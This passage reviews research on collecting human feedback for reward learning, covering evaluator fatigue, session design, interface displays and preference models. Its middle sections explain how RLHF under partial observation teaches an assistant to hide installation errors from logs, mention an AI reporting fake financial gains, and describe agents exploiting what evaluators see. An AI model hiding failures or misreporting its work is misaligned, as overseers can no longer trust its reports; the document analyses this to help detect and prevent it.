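*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* compared three ways of asking people for their preferences about an assistive robot. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing a meal, then gave feedback on its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each person used all three methods, in varied order.

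| Method | Average time | Amount completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Spoken or written comments | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 of 153 |

At that pace, about 44 seconds per comparison, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Comments scored better than comparisons on every NASA-TLX subscale. They were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, though they took two minutes longer. Their average effort and frustration scores were higher than the questionnaire's because of one participant, who gave comments straight after the comparisons and was still very tired.

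The researchers set the 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue, so the 41 comparisons show how fast people worked, not when they became exhausted. The comparison method was also unusually laborious because it included every possible pair. A system that picks informative pairs would need fewer, although the researchers considered even that too much for these users. They didn't compare the robot behaviour each method would produce, so it is unclear whether the comments captured people's wishes as well as a full set of comparisons would have.

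Ratings also seem to be easier than comparisons. White and colleagues had 20 people train simulated robots for 30 minutes with each method, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. Participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, and found comparisons more demanding and discouraging. However, each comparison covers two clips, so people got through about 17 clips per minute when comparing and 14 when rating. The ratings also had only two levels, the simplest possible scale. Overall, participants liked the two methods equally. One preferred comparisons because they were more challenging, so reducing workload can also make a task duller.

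Eight people in Kharyal and colleagues' study gave 100 ratings per task and reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is low, but the study had no comparison condition for workload. Demonstrations probably demand more than ratings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people reported lower workload when they corrected a drone-control policy than when they flew the drones themselves, on every subscale except physical demand. Of the 30 people who agreed to take part, only 11 gave demonstrations and completed the survey.

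### Mood and shared strain

Mood could affect feedback even when an evaluator is alert, because people judge how good something is partly by how they feel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that evaluators under prolonged strain start to favour chatbot answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or from other work, such as labelling violent content for the same contractor.

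This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking. Its argument about averaging is useful all the same. Let $p_0$ be the probability that evaluators prefer the sympathetic answer under ordinary conditions, $f$ the share of judgements they make under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain causes. The overall probability is then

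$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Collecting more judgements under the same conditions leaves $f\delta$ unchanged. If strain affects 20% of judgements ($f$) and raises the chance of preferring the sympathetic answer by 15 percentage points ($\delta$), an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward difference moves from zero to 0.12. Training the chatbot can then magnify the effect. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that reward difference multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

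Shared conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it among RLHF evaluators.

A project team can test for strain by checking whether an evaluator's preferences shift during a session as the recent share of distressing prompts rises. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the strain hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

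### Assigning work by predicted fatigue

Some systems try to predict tiredness and assign work accordingly. The one by Zhang and colleagues, called FALCON, decides whether a person or an AI classifier should label each image. It keeps a count, $\rho$, of the images the person has handled so far. The person's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

$$w(\rho) = w_{base} + \frac{w_{peak}-w_{base}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_{mid})}}$$

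Here $w_{peak}$ and $w_{base}$ are the highest and lowest accuracy, $k$ sets how steep the decline is, and $\rho_{mid}$ is the count at which half the decline has happened. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five images, and drops to 85% by about the 38th and 73% by the 60th. FALCON learns to reserve the person's help for the images where it is most useful.

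FALCON was more accurate than four competing methods, but the tests used only simulated people. Their answers were generated from the same kind of curve that FALCON trained on, so the result shows that this kind of planning works if real people tire as the curve describes. The simulated people never recover during a session, so the model can't be used to work out how long a break should be. Their mistakes are also random, so the model doesn't account for people relying on easy cues.

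The master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) ranks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and gives each item to the most suitable one. This reduced labelling errors, again with simulated annotators. Their mood varied with the time of day, and fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. The simulation made accuracy depend on mood and fatigue, so using them to choose annotators was likely to help.

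Choosing which person answers a query suits reward learning better than handing the query to an AI. Using the reward model's own prediction in place of a tired evaluator's answer gives the model no new information. The project should send the query to another person or wait.

### Why the order has to be random

Suppose an evaluator answers 60 queries, half of them easy and half hard. In one scenario, she never tires and is right on 90% of the easy queries and 70% of the hard ones. In the other, difficulty doesn't affect her accuracy, but fatigue lowers it from 90% in the first half of the session to 70% in the second.

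| What affects accuracy | Easy queries first: first half, second half | Random order: first half, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% |
| Fatigue only | 90%, 70% | 90%, 70% |

If the easy queries come first, the two scenarios produce identical records, and no later analysis can tell them apart. Random order gives both halves of the session roughly the same mix of queries, so a decline must come from something that changes over the session. Each evaluator should get a different random order, so that every query comes early for some people and late for others. This also evens out the influence of neighbouring items, which matters because *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* found that people's judgements depend on the order of the items they see.

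Online collection makes this harder, because queries tend to become more difficult as the agent improves, and the later clips don't exist yet at the start. The solution is to set aside some old clips and mix them in throughout.

Random order spreads the effects of fatigue evenly, though it doesn't prevent fatigue. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between two batches from different days but was flat within each batch. Because the order was random, the jump affected all groups of examples alike, so comparisons between groups remained fairly safe.

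### A session plan

A session for comparing short clips could run as follows:

1. The evaluator rates her tiredness from 0 to 10 and answers about 25 practice queries, which the project leaves out of training.
2. She compares clips for 15 minutes, in random order and with random sides. The first few minutes include four queries that will return later and three with flaws known to the team.
3. She takes a five-minute break away from the screen.
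4. She works for another 15 minutes. Near the end, the four queries return with their sides swapped, along with three new ones with known flaws.
5. She rates her tiredness again and stops for at least an hour.

Thirty minutes of work matches the limits in the rating and assistive-robot studies, but neither study tested other lengths. It is a starting point that can be shortened if answers get worse toward the end of a session. People with motor impairments may need much shorter sessions. For long texts, a time limit makes more sense than a fixed number of queries, since a single query may take 20 minutes.

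The practice queries come first because evaluators' performance changes quickly at the beginning. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), labelling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets. If the early test queries fell in that period, improvement from practice could cancel out a decline from fatigue. Half of the evaluators should also see the two sets of known flaws in the opposite order, in case one set is harder.

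Some inconsistency on repeated queries is normal. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two annotators gave the same label to only 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats, with no clear sign of fatigue. Four repeats are far too few to assess one person on one evening. Even with 20 repeats and a usual consistency of 80%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so the project should pool results across sessions before changing the schedule.

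Evaluators should be able to stop at any point and still be paid for the time they have worked, and the session should end on time even if queries remain. An immediate break is also sensible for an evaluator who caught the early flaws but misses two of the three late ones.

Long runs of the same answer can also trigger a break, but the threshold must suit the task. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run exceeds 1.8. With two buttons and random sides, an attentive evaluator averages 2 and would set it off constantly. A single run of eight is also a poor trigger, because it has about an even chance of occurring by luck in 200 comparisons. For a run of twelve, the chance is about one in 20. Checking for runs also misses some careless answering. A few of the museum visitors got stuck and alternated rapidly between good and bad, which produces no long runs. Queries with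 known flaws can catch both patterns.

For projects that last weeks, Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend repeating a few fixed items at the start of each batch and having everyone finish the batch within about 48 hours. They also favour shared sessions where people label the same items at once. Shared sessions would probably raise agreement, but people who are tired or upset at the same time may make the same mistakes. It would be safer to keep the 48-hour window and have evaluators see each query at different times of day and at different points in their sessions.

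## Deciding what the interface shows

Even a rested, well-briefed evaluator can judge only what the interface shows. A camera may miss a rocking glass, a log may leave out an error, and a chatbot may run its web searches in the background. The interface designer decides which of these missing details to show. Adding information has drawbacks, because evaluators have limited time to take it in and may copy an answer that the screen suggests.

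### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of the agent's behaviour. In their model, the agent produces a history $s$, meaning everything that happened. The evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each history that could lie behind it. She then values the observation at the average return she expects, where the return $G(s)$ is the total reward of a history:

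$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with this believed return in place of the real one. An ordinary reward model is fitted as if the two were the same, so the believed return is assigned to whatever the agent actually did. Lang and colleagues proved that, if a given history always produces the same observation, the best policy under RLHF with unlimited comparisons is then the one with the highest average believed return. Collecting more comparisons therefore reduces uncertainty in the learned reward without correcting this error.

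One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads the log, and the assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation earns 10 more. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another 1.

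Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. An attempt earns 3.5 points on average with normal logging and 3 with hidden errors. But when an attempt with hidden errors fails, the log shows only the drivers, exactly as if the assistant had stopped there. If the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely, she values that log at −2, although the real return is −5. The average believed return of hiding errors is therefore 4.5, more than the 3.5 for normal logging, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

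### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. Both use the evaluator's average errors. The overestimation error $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount by which she values histories too highly, and the underestimation error $\bar{E}^-$ is the average amount by which she values them too low. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average real return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{obs}(\pi)$ its average believed return. Compared with a reference policy, $\pi$ shows

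- **deceptive inflation** if both $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{obs}$ are higher, so that it looks better while the evaluator overestimates it more;
- **overjustification** if both $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are lower, so that the evaluator underestimates it less but it does worse in reality.

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates by 1.5 points on average, compared with zero under normal logging. The definition is based on the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and doesn't require intent by the agent.

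In the overjustification example, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The default log records only errors, so it stays empty if the installation succeeds. The assistant can instead produce a long, detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. But if she doubts that an empty log means success, the assistant learns to produce the long one. Ana's robot would do the same if it doubled the cleaning time by holding every glass up to the camera after dusting it to reassure her.

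Under the paper's main theorem, if the policy that RLHF treats as best is not truly best, and RLHF would not choose the truly best policy, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Telling evaluators to be suspicious isn't enough. In the CUDA example, an evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before normal logging scores higher than hiding errors. Suspicion can also backfire. If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4 points, while an attempt with normal logging averages −2.5. The assistant then learns to make an attempt that isn't worthwhile, because stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator takes for a hidden failure.

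### A policy that looks better and works worse

The same reversal can happen with two policies that differ only in how often they succeed and how often they appear to succeed. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Policy | Succeeds | Appears to succeed | Evaluator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 30 points too high |
| B | 80% | 70% | 10 points too low |

Training favours A by 20 points, when B is really better by 20. The two errors add up to a swing of 40 points.

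If each query shows one randomly chosen run from each policy, A appears to succeed and B to fail in 27% of pairs (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse happens in 7%. The evaluator therefore prefers A in about 79% of the pairs where the runs look different. If she could see the real outcomes, she would prefer B in 73% of the pairs where the outcomes differed. Other evaluators with the same view would agree with her, so high agreement would again not show that the preferences are correct.

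If A's error comes only from failures that look like successes, and B's comes only from successes that look like failures, A meets both definitions above. Compared with B, it has more overestimation and a higher apparent score, which meets one definition, and less underestimation and a lower real score, which meets the other.

Fully inspecting a random sample of runs would reveal the problem. With 100 runs of each policy, the real 20-point difference would be measured with a standard error of about six points. It helps to repeat the inspection for each new version of the policy and compare the verified success rate with the apparent one. If the apparent rate keeps rising while the verified rate stays level or falls, the agent is probably learning to exploit the view.

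### Modelling what the evaluator could see

A system that is given the evaluator's beliefs can avoid attributing her answer to the wrong behaviour. It searches for a return function whose values, computed from what she believed happened, match her choices, instead of assuming that she saw the real history. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation task.

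| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF learns to | With her beliefs modelled, it learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Attempt with normal log |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Attempt with normal log | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skip NumPy | Install with default log | Install with default log |
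| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install with long log | Install with default log | Install with default log |

Modelling her beliefs fixed three of the four cases. The first failed because of what the paper calls ambiguity, meaning different return functions would have produced the same answers.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely and values each at 10. Values of 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it have the same average, so they fit her choices equally well. A system that learns these values instead will hide errors even though it models her beliefs perfectly. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish these values from her actual ones.

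In mathematical terms, the feedback determines the return function (up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour) if and only if

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ converts returns into believed returns and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ converts the rewards of single states into returns. The condition means that any change to the returns that some reward function could produce would also change at least one believed return. The NumPy task meets this condition and the CUDA task does not. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck. They also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. Where there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

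People don't form a probability for every possible history, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If the system's model of the evaluator includes her belief that the ball was in the hand, it can attribute her praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

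Ana's shelf illustrates a practical consequence of their condition for removing ambiguity. Suppose she scores clips out of five and cares about two features, a clean shelf and contact with a glass. The robot's arm blocks the view whenever it touches a glass, so she always believes there was no contact and gives every clean shelf a 5. Her scores contain no information about how much she minds contact. Then she sees one clip from a better angle, notices a glass being knocked, and gives the clip a 1. Contact evidently lowers her score by 4 points. If the robot's touch sensors recorded contact in any of the earlier clips she gave a 5, the system can now lower those scores to 1 as well.

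In general, the feature combinations that evaluators believe they see must vary enough that adding and subtracting them can reproduce the combinations that really occur. A project should therefore show evaluators some clear examples of each failure that its normal view tends to hide.

The system also needs a model of what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré show that this model need not be exact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. So far they have only proposed building it from a large pretrained AI model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that such methods rely on hand-specified belief states, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks. For most projects, moving the camera or logging the errors is easier than modelling how not seeing the errors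 affects evaluators' feedback.

Some information is missing because it doesn't exist yet. A customer who rates an adviser's recommendation straight away can't know whether the product will suit her. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators simulated future outcomes before they judge. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate feedback did, and users remained highly satisfied. But evaluators then depend on the simulation, and the paper acknowledges that a simple one may miss complicated longer-term consequences.

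### Telling evaluators what to look for

An evaluator may be looking at something else even when the relevant behaviour is on screen. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested short explanations that name the quality the robot needs to learn about. Twelve people compared simulated clips of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The arm had to keep the cup upright, stay near the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person.

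The study varied two things, and every participant went through all four combinations:

- The robot's starting assumptions, or prior. The "uninformed" prior came from earlier demonstrations that had covered one objective poorly, and it included the resulting mistakes. The "informed" prior kept what the demonstrations had taught well, discarded what they suggested about the neglected objective, and treated irrelevant objects as unimportant.
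- The explanation. In half the conditions, a message named the neglected objective and asked participants to focus on it when comparing clips.

Participants answered ten queries for each of two tasks in each condition. The researchers then used the true reward to score the clips that the learned reward ranked highest.

| Outcome | Effect of informed prior | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of learned reward | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
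| Workload (NASA-TLX) | No effect (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| Ease of answering | Not reported | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding the purpose of queries | Not reported | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Feeling able to express what the robot needs to learn | Not reported | No clear effect (p = 0.113) |

The informed prior and the explanation both had large effects on the learned reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). The prior made the robot ask about the neglected objective, and the explanation made people attend to it. The lower workload is encouraging, since an extra message could easily have made the task more tiring.

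However, the study tested the explanations under favourable conditions. The robot always correctly identified what it didn't know, whereas a mistaken diagnosis would direct everyone's attention to the wrong place. The researchers also gave participants their objectives, so the experiment can show that explanations help people apply a given standard, but not whether they distort people's own preferences.

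There are signs that they might. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named objective compared with the others, and another liked balancing the objectives herself. Participants' rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference for explanations.

When the method learns from an answer given after an explanation, it assumes that only the named objective influenced the choice. If Ana reads "focus on the distance from the glasses" but picks a clip because it is quicker, the system will draw a false conclusion about distance.

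Explanations can also cause problems when evaluators follow the instruction perfectly. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when the demonstrations had neglected only one objective, explanations helped over the first few queries, but the learned reward then got worse. The learner could tell from the answers that the neglected objective mattered, but not how much of the other objectives to give up for it. Ana's robot might learn that more distance is always better and end up not dusting the shelf at all. The researchers suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested this with people. Until it is tested, a reasonable compromise is to use focused explanations for the first few queries and then ask for overall judgements without them.

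### When a displayed score leaks the answer

Some interfaces also display a score for each clip. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers answered a total of 400 queries comparing clips of a simulated robot opening a window. Above each clip, the interface showed its return under the simulator's true reward function. The researchers intended this number as a tiebreaker for clips that looked alike, and they asked volunteers to avoid declaring ties.

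They argue that people did not simply follow the displayed score. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score because the movement in the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect. People could therefore overrule the score when they saw a clear difference, but this result doesn't show what they did when they saw none, which is when the score was supposed to help. The study had no group that worked without the display, so the display's influence is unknown.

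That influence could be large. Suppose an evaluator sees a clear difference in 60% of pairs and picks the better clip in 90% of those. If she guesses on the rest, her overall accuracy is 74%, but following the true return on those pairs would raise it to 94%. The extra 20 points come from the simulator, and an experiment that reported them as human feedback would make learning from people look easier than it is. A comparison between two learning methods could still be fair if both used the same display.

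Outside a simulator there is usually no true return to show, and showing the reward model's own prediction instead is worse than showing the true return. If the evaluator follows the prediction whenever she is unsure, 40% of her labels repeat what the model predicted, which makes its mistakes look like human preferences. The model's accuracy on the collected labels will also improve, which might be mistaken for progress.

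A displayed number gives away the answer when it already combines the relevant qualities into a verdict that the evaluator can copy. If the interface shows "Touched one glass, took 40 seconds", Ana still has to decide whether the time saved was worth the risk, whereas she can copy "Score: 7.2" without considering that tradeoff. Some preference models assume that people judge by a particular statistic. Displaying that statistic so that people do judge by it raises separate issues of training and wording.

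A project can easily measure how much a displayed score influences evaluators by hiding it on a random half of the queries and comparing how often they choose the higher-scoring clip with and without it. If the difference appears mostly in pairs that look alike, evaluators are probably copying the score, and the labels they gave those pairs while the score was visible should not count as independent human judgements.

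### Showing the agent's uncertainty or performance

A display can also describe the agent rather than the clips. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested two such displays with volunteers who trained a Tetris-playing agent over the internet. The volunteers pressed one key for good moves and another for bad moves, and the agent chose the moves it predicted would earn the most approval. Volunteers could train the agent as often as they liked for a week.

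The researchers analysed 51 trainers in three groups. One group used the ordinary interface. Another saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and the third saw a similar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

| Display | Feedback compared with ordinary interface | Time spent training | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
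| Uncertainty | 390% more | 128% more | 645.1 |
| Performance | 165% more | 220% more | 1,241.8 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave nearly five times as much feedback as the ordinary group, but their agents played worst. The differences in play were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract describes them as real effects. The increases in feedback are better supported.

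Li, Hung and colleagues explain the pattern with the maxim "you get what you measure". On their account, trainers who saw uncertainty tried to reduce it, and trainers who saw performance tried to improve it. The way they calculated uncertainty makes this plausible. It was a weighted distance between the current position and the three most similar positions that had already received feedback:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

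The bar dropped for similar positions after any key press, whether or not the judgement was right. Trainers in this group also gave feedback on a wider range of positions, including awkwardly shaped stacks that the researchers thought were of little use for learning. Trainers who concentrated their feedback on fewer positions had better agents.

Later work supports the effect on engagement. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which people gave a robot more feedback when it showed uncertainty by looking back and forth between objects. In *AI2T* (2024), a study of people teaching an agent that would become a tutoring program, the interface displayed the agent's confidence on each problem. One participant said they would have stopped teaching earlier if they hadn't seen low confidence on problems they thought the agent had mastered. Correcting a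 false belief about the agent, as the display did here, is a better reason to show uncertainty than getting more key presses. But a single comment is weak evidence, and neither source shows whether the extra feedback produces better agents.

If a performance chart shows apparent success, trainers who try to raise the number will reward policy A from the earlier example, so the chart should use verified outcomes where possible. Designers who display uncertainty should judge the display by the quality of the learned behaviour, because the amount of feedback can rise while quality falls.

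### Full detail, summary or explanation

To fill a gap in what the evaluator sees, a designer can show the complete record, condense it, or highlight the part that matters.

| Option | What it adds | How it can overload | How it can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | Failures that nobody anticipated | Long logs and recordings leave time for fewer queries | Evaluators skim, and notice whatever is most vivid |
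| Summary | An overview of much more behaviour | Many summaries at once are hard to compare | Whoever selects the contents decides what stays hidden |
| Explanation | A reason to look at a particular feature | It is one more thing to read and remember | Other qualities get less weight |

Full detail can be worth a lot of extra time. If a quick view gives 70% accuracy and a full view gives 90%, each answer from the full view carries about 4.5 times as much information, assuming that the errors are random, so the full view is worth using even if each query takes up to 4.5 times as long. This comparison doesn't hold if the quick view hides a particular kind of failure, because no number of quick answers can reveal it. But full detail only helps evaluators who have the time and expertise to use it.

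Summaries work well for questions about overall patterns, such as whether a walking robot usually stays upright. The 2021 survey describes summaries that use several runs to show how an agent behaves in key situations. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), participants compared groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time. After 21 minutes of feedback with each interface, the group version produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. This is promising, but if the interfaces were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time.

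The agent should not write its own summary without an independent check. Lang and colleagues assume in their theory that the agent cannot directly control what the evaluator sees, but writing the summary gives it that control. They mention an AI system that manages someone's money and reports gains that never happened. Sensor readings, test results and error logs are safer sources, provided that the agent can't edit them.

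When an interface shows a short view with the full record one click away, people open the record only if something looks wrong, so they miss failures that the short view hides well. It is therefore better to choose some queries at random for full inspection. Lang and colleagues suggest a similar mix of more demanding judgements based on complete information and easier ones based on partial views.

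For Ana's robot, the app could by default show two synchronised clips from the front of the shelf, with a marker whenever a sensor detects contact. About one query in twenty could include the full recording from every camera. After some of her choices, the app could also ask whether she thinks the robot touched a glass, and compare her reply with the sensor record. Asking afterwards keeps the question from influencing that choice, although it may make her more alert to contact in later queries. The log should record which view she had and whether she opened anything else, because a change of camera halfway through the project could otherwise look like a change in what she wants.

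## Wording the question, setting the response format and timing the request

Evaluators who see the same clips from the same camera may still interpret the question differently. When Ana sees the question "Which do you prefer?" in the app, she can judge what happened in each clip or how sensibly the robot acted. If she judges what happened, she may pick clip B, because the shelf was clean sooner and nothing broke. If she judges how sensibly the robot acted, she may pick clip A, because sweeping a duster between crystal glasses is a bad idea even when they survive. The learning algorithm has to be designed around one interpretation, which may not be the one she used.

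### Partial return and regret

Most algorithms assume that people compare partial return, the reward collected within each segment. This is the $R$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

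$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[R_\sigma + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

$V^*$ is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation, so the bracket is the best total still possible after the segment. A segment of perfect decisions has zero regret. The preference model keeps its logistic form, but B's regret minus A's regret replaces $R_A - R_B$.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a delivery van on a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 44. In one segment, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves straight towards the destination. Coins stay in place after they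 are collected, so the van can collect the same two again on its way back.

| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible afterwards | 50 − 9 + 2 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best total | 42 | 44 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose the coin path about 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the direct path about as often.

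If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it learns the advantage of each action and treats that as the reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The resulting behaviour can still be good, but an engineer who reads the learned values as rewards will misinterpret them.

Partial return also has a weakness. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises the total for every three-move segment by 6, so no comparison between two such segments changes. But the van now earns a point per move, so it collects the most reward by never arriving. As Knox and colleagues point out, the algorithm can't learn from comparisons of equally long segments which of the two rewards is correct.

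The partial return and regret models also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, so the regret is positive. A third model, change in expected return, includes both the lucky result and the prospects at the end of the segment. It's identical to regret when nothing is random.

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, and the regret model predicted the answers better. The difference between the models matters mainly for robots and other agents that act over many steps. Most chatbot training compares single responses, for which the two models are largely the same.

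### Displaying, teaching and asking

A mismatch can be fixed by changing the algorithm's assumption or by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second. They recruited people online, taught them the van's rewards, and asked each person to compare 35 to 50 pairs of segments. They tested four interventions:

1. **Display.** The screen showed each segment's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it was a proof of concept.
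2. **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two statistics and practised on 12 comparisons with corrections. The question also changed, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?"
3. **Training, then a new domain.** After the same training, participants compared segments from a spaceship game with different rewards.
4. **Wording only.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

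The researchers also ran a follow-up to the wording test on a map with tunnels that sent the van to random places. They targeted regret and change in expected return, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to target change in expected return.

The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the target model. For the learned reward, the researchers trained on subsets of the answers and counted how often the resulting policy came close to the best possible one. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes in agreement.

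| Intervention and target | People (intervention, control) | Agreement (control, intervention) | Learned reward against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display, partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6%, 75.3%* | Better |
| Display, regret | 43, 42 | 55.9%, 75.8%* | Better |
| Training, partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7%, 75.5%* | Worse |
| Training, regret | 10, 10 | 68.8%, 75.4%* | Better |
| New domain, partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0%, 86.3%* | Better |
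| New domain, regret | 10, 10 | 72.9%, 72.6% | Better |
| Wording, partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8%, 65.2%* | Better |
| Wording, regret | 9, 9 | 69.9%, 68.7% | Better |
| Wording with tunnels, change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8%, 69.4% | Better |
| Wording with tunnels, regret | 10, 10 | 65.9%, 61.2% | Mixed |

People can clearly learn to answer by partial return, and a single sentence shifted their answers about ten percentage points towards it. The evidence that they can learn to answer by regret is weaker. Displaying or teaching regret helped, but asking about "decision-making" had no measurable effect, perhaps because people already judged by regret.

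The study's effects are less certain than its significance tests suggest. The tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although ten people gave about 50 answers each. The researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without statistical tests. They also excluded 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment for failing a comprehension check. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

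Training in partial return raised agreement by 22 points, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant-shift problem, saying that the randomly generated segments included too few pairs in which one van finished early. When they added 50 such comparisons artificially, the learned reward improved. Conforming answers don't help much if the pairs lack the necessary information, so choosing the segments matters just as much.

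Regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). But these ratings are better evidence that the task was harder than that people were tired, and 2.4 is close to "very easy". The researchers also note that the control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but haven't tested this.

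On the tunnel map, the "start with" question significantly shifted answers towards regret, which was not its target. The researchers had chosen their questions by a vote among themselves. Researchers who want to influence answers through wording should pilot several versions and check the effect of each. Changing the wording takes little effort, while the full training took about half an hour per person, twice as long as a session without it.

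### Is it fair to shape the answers?

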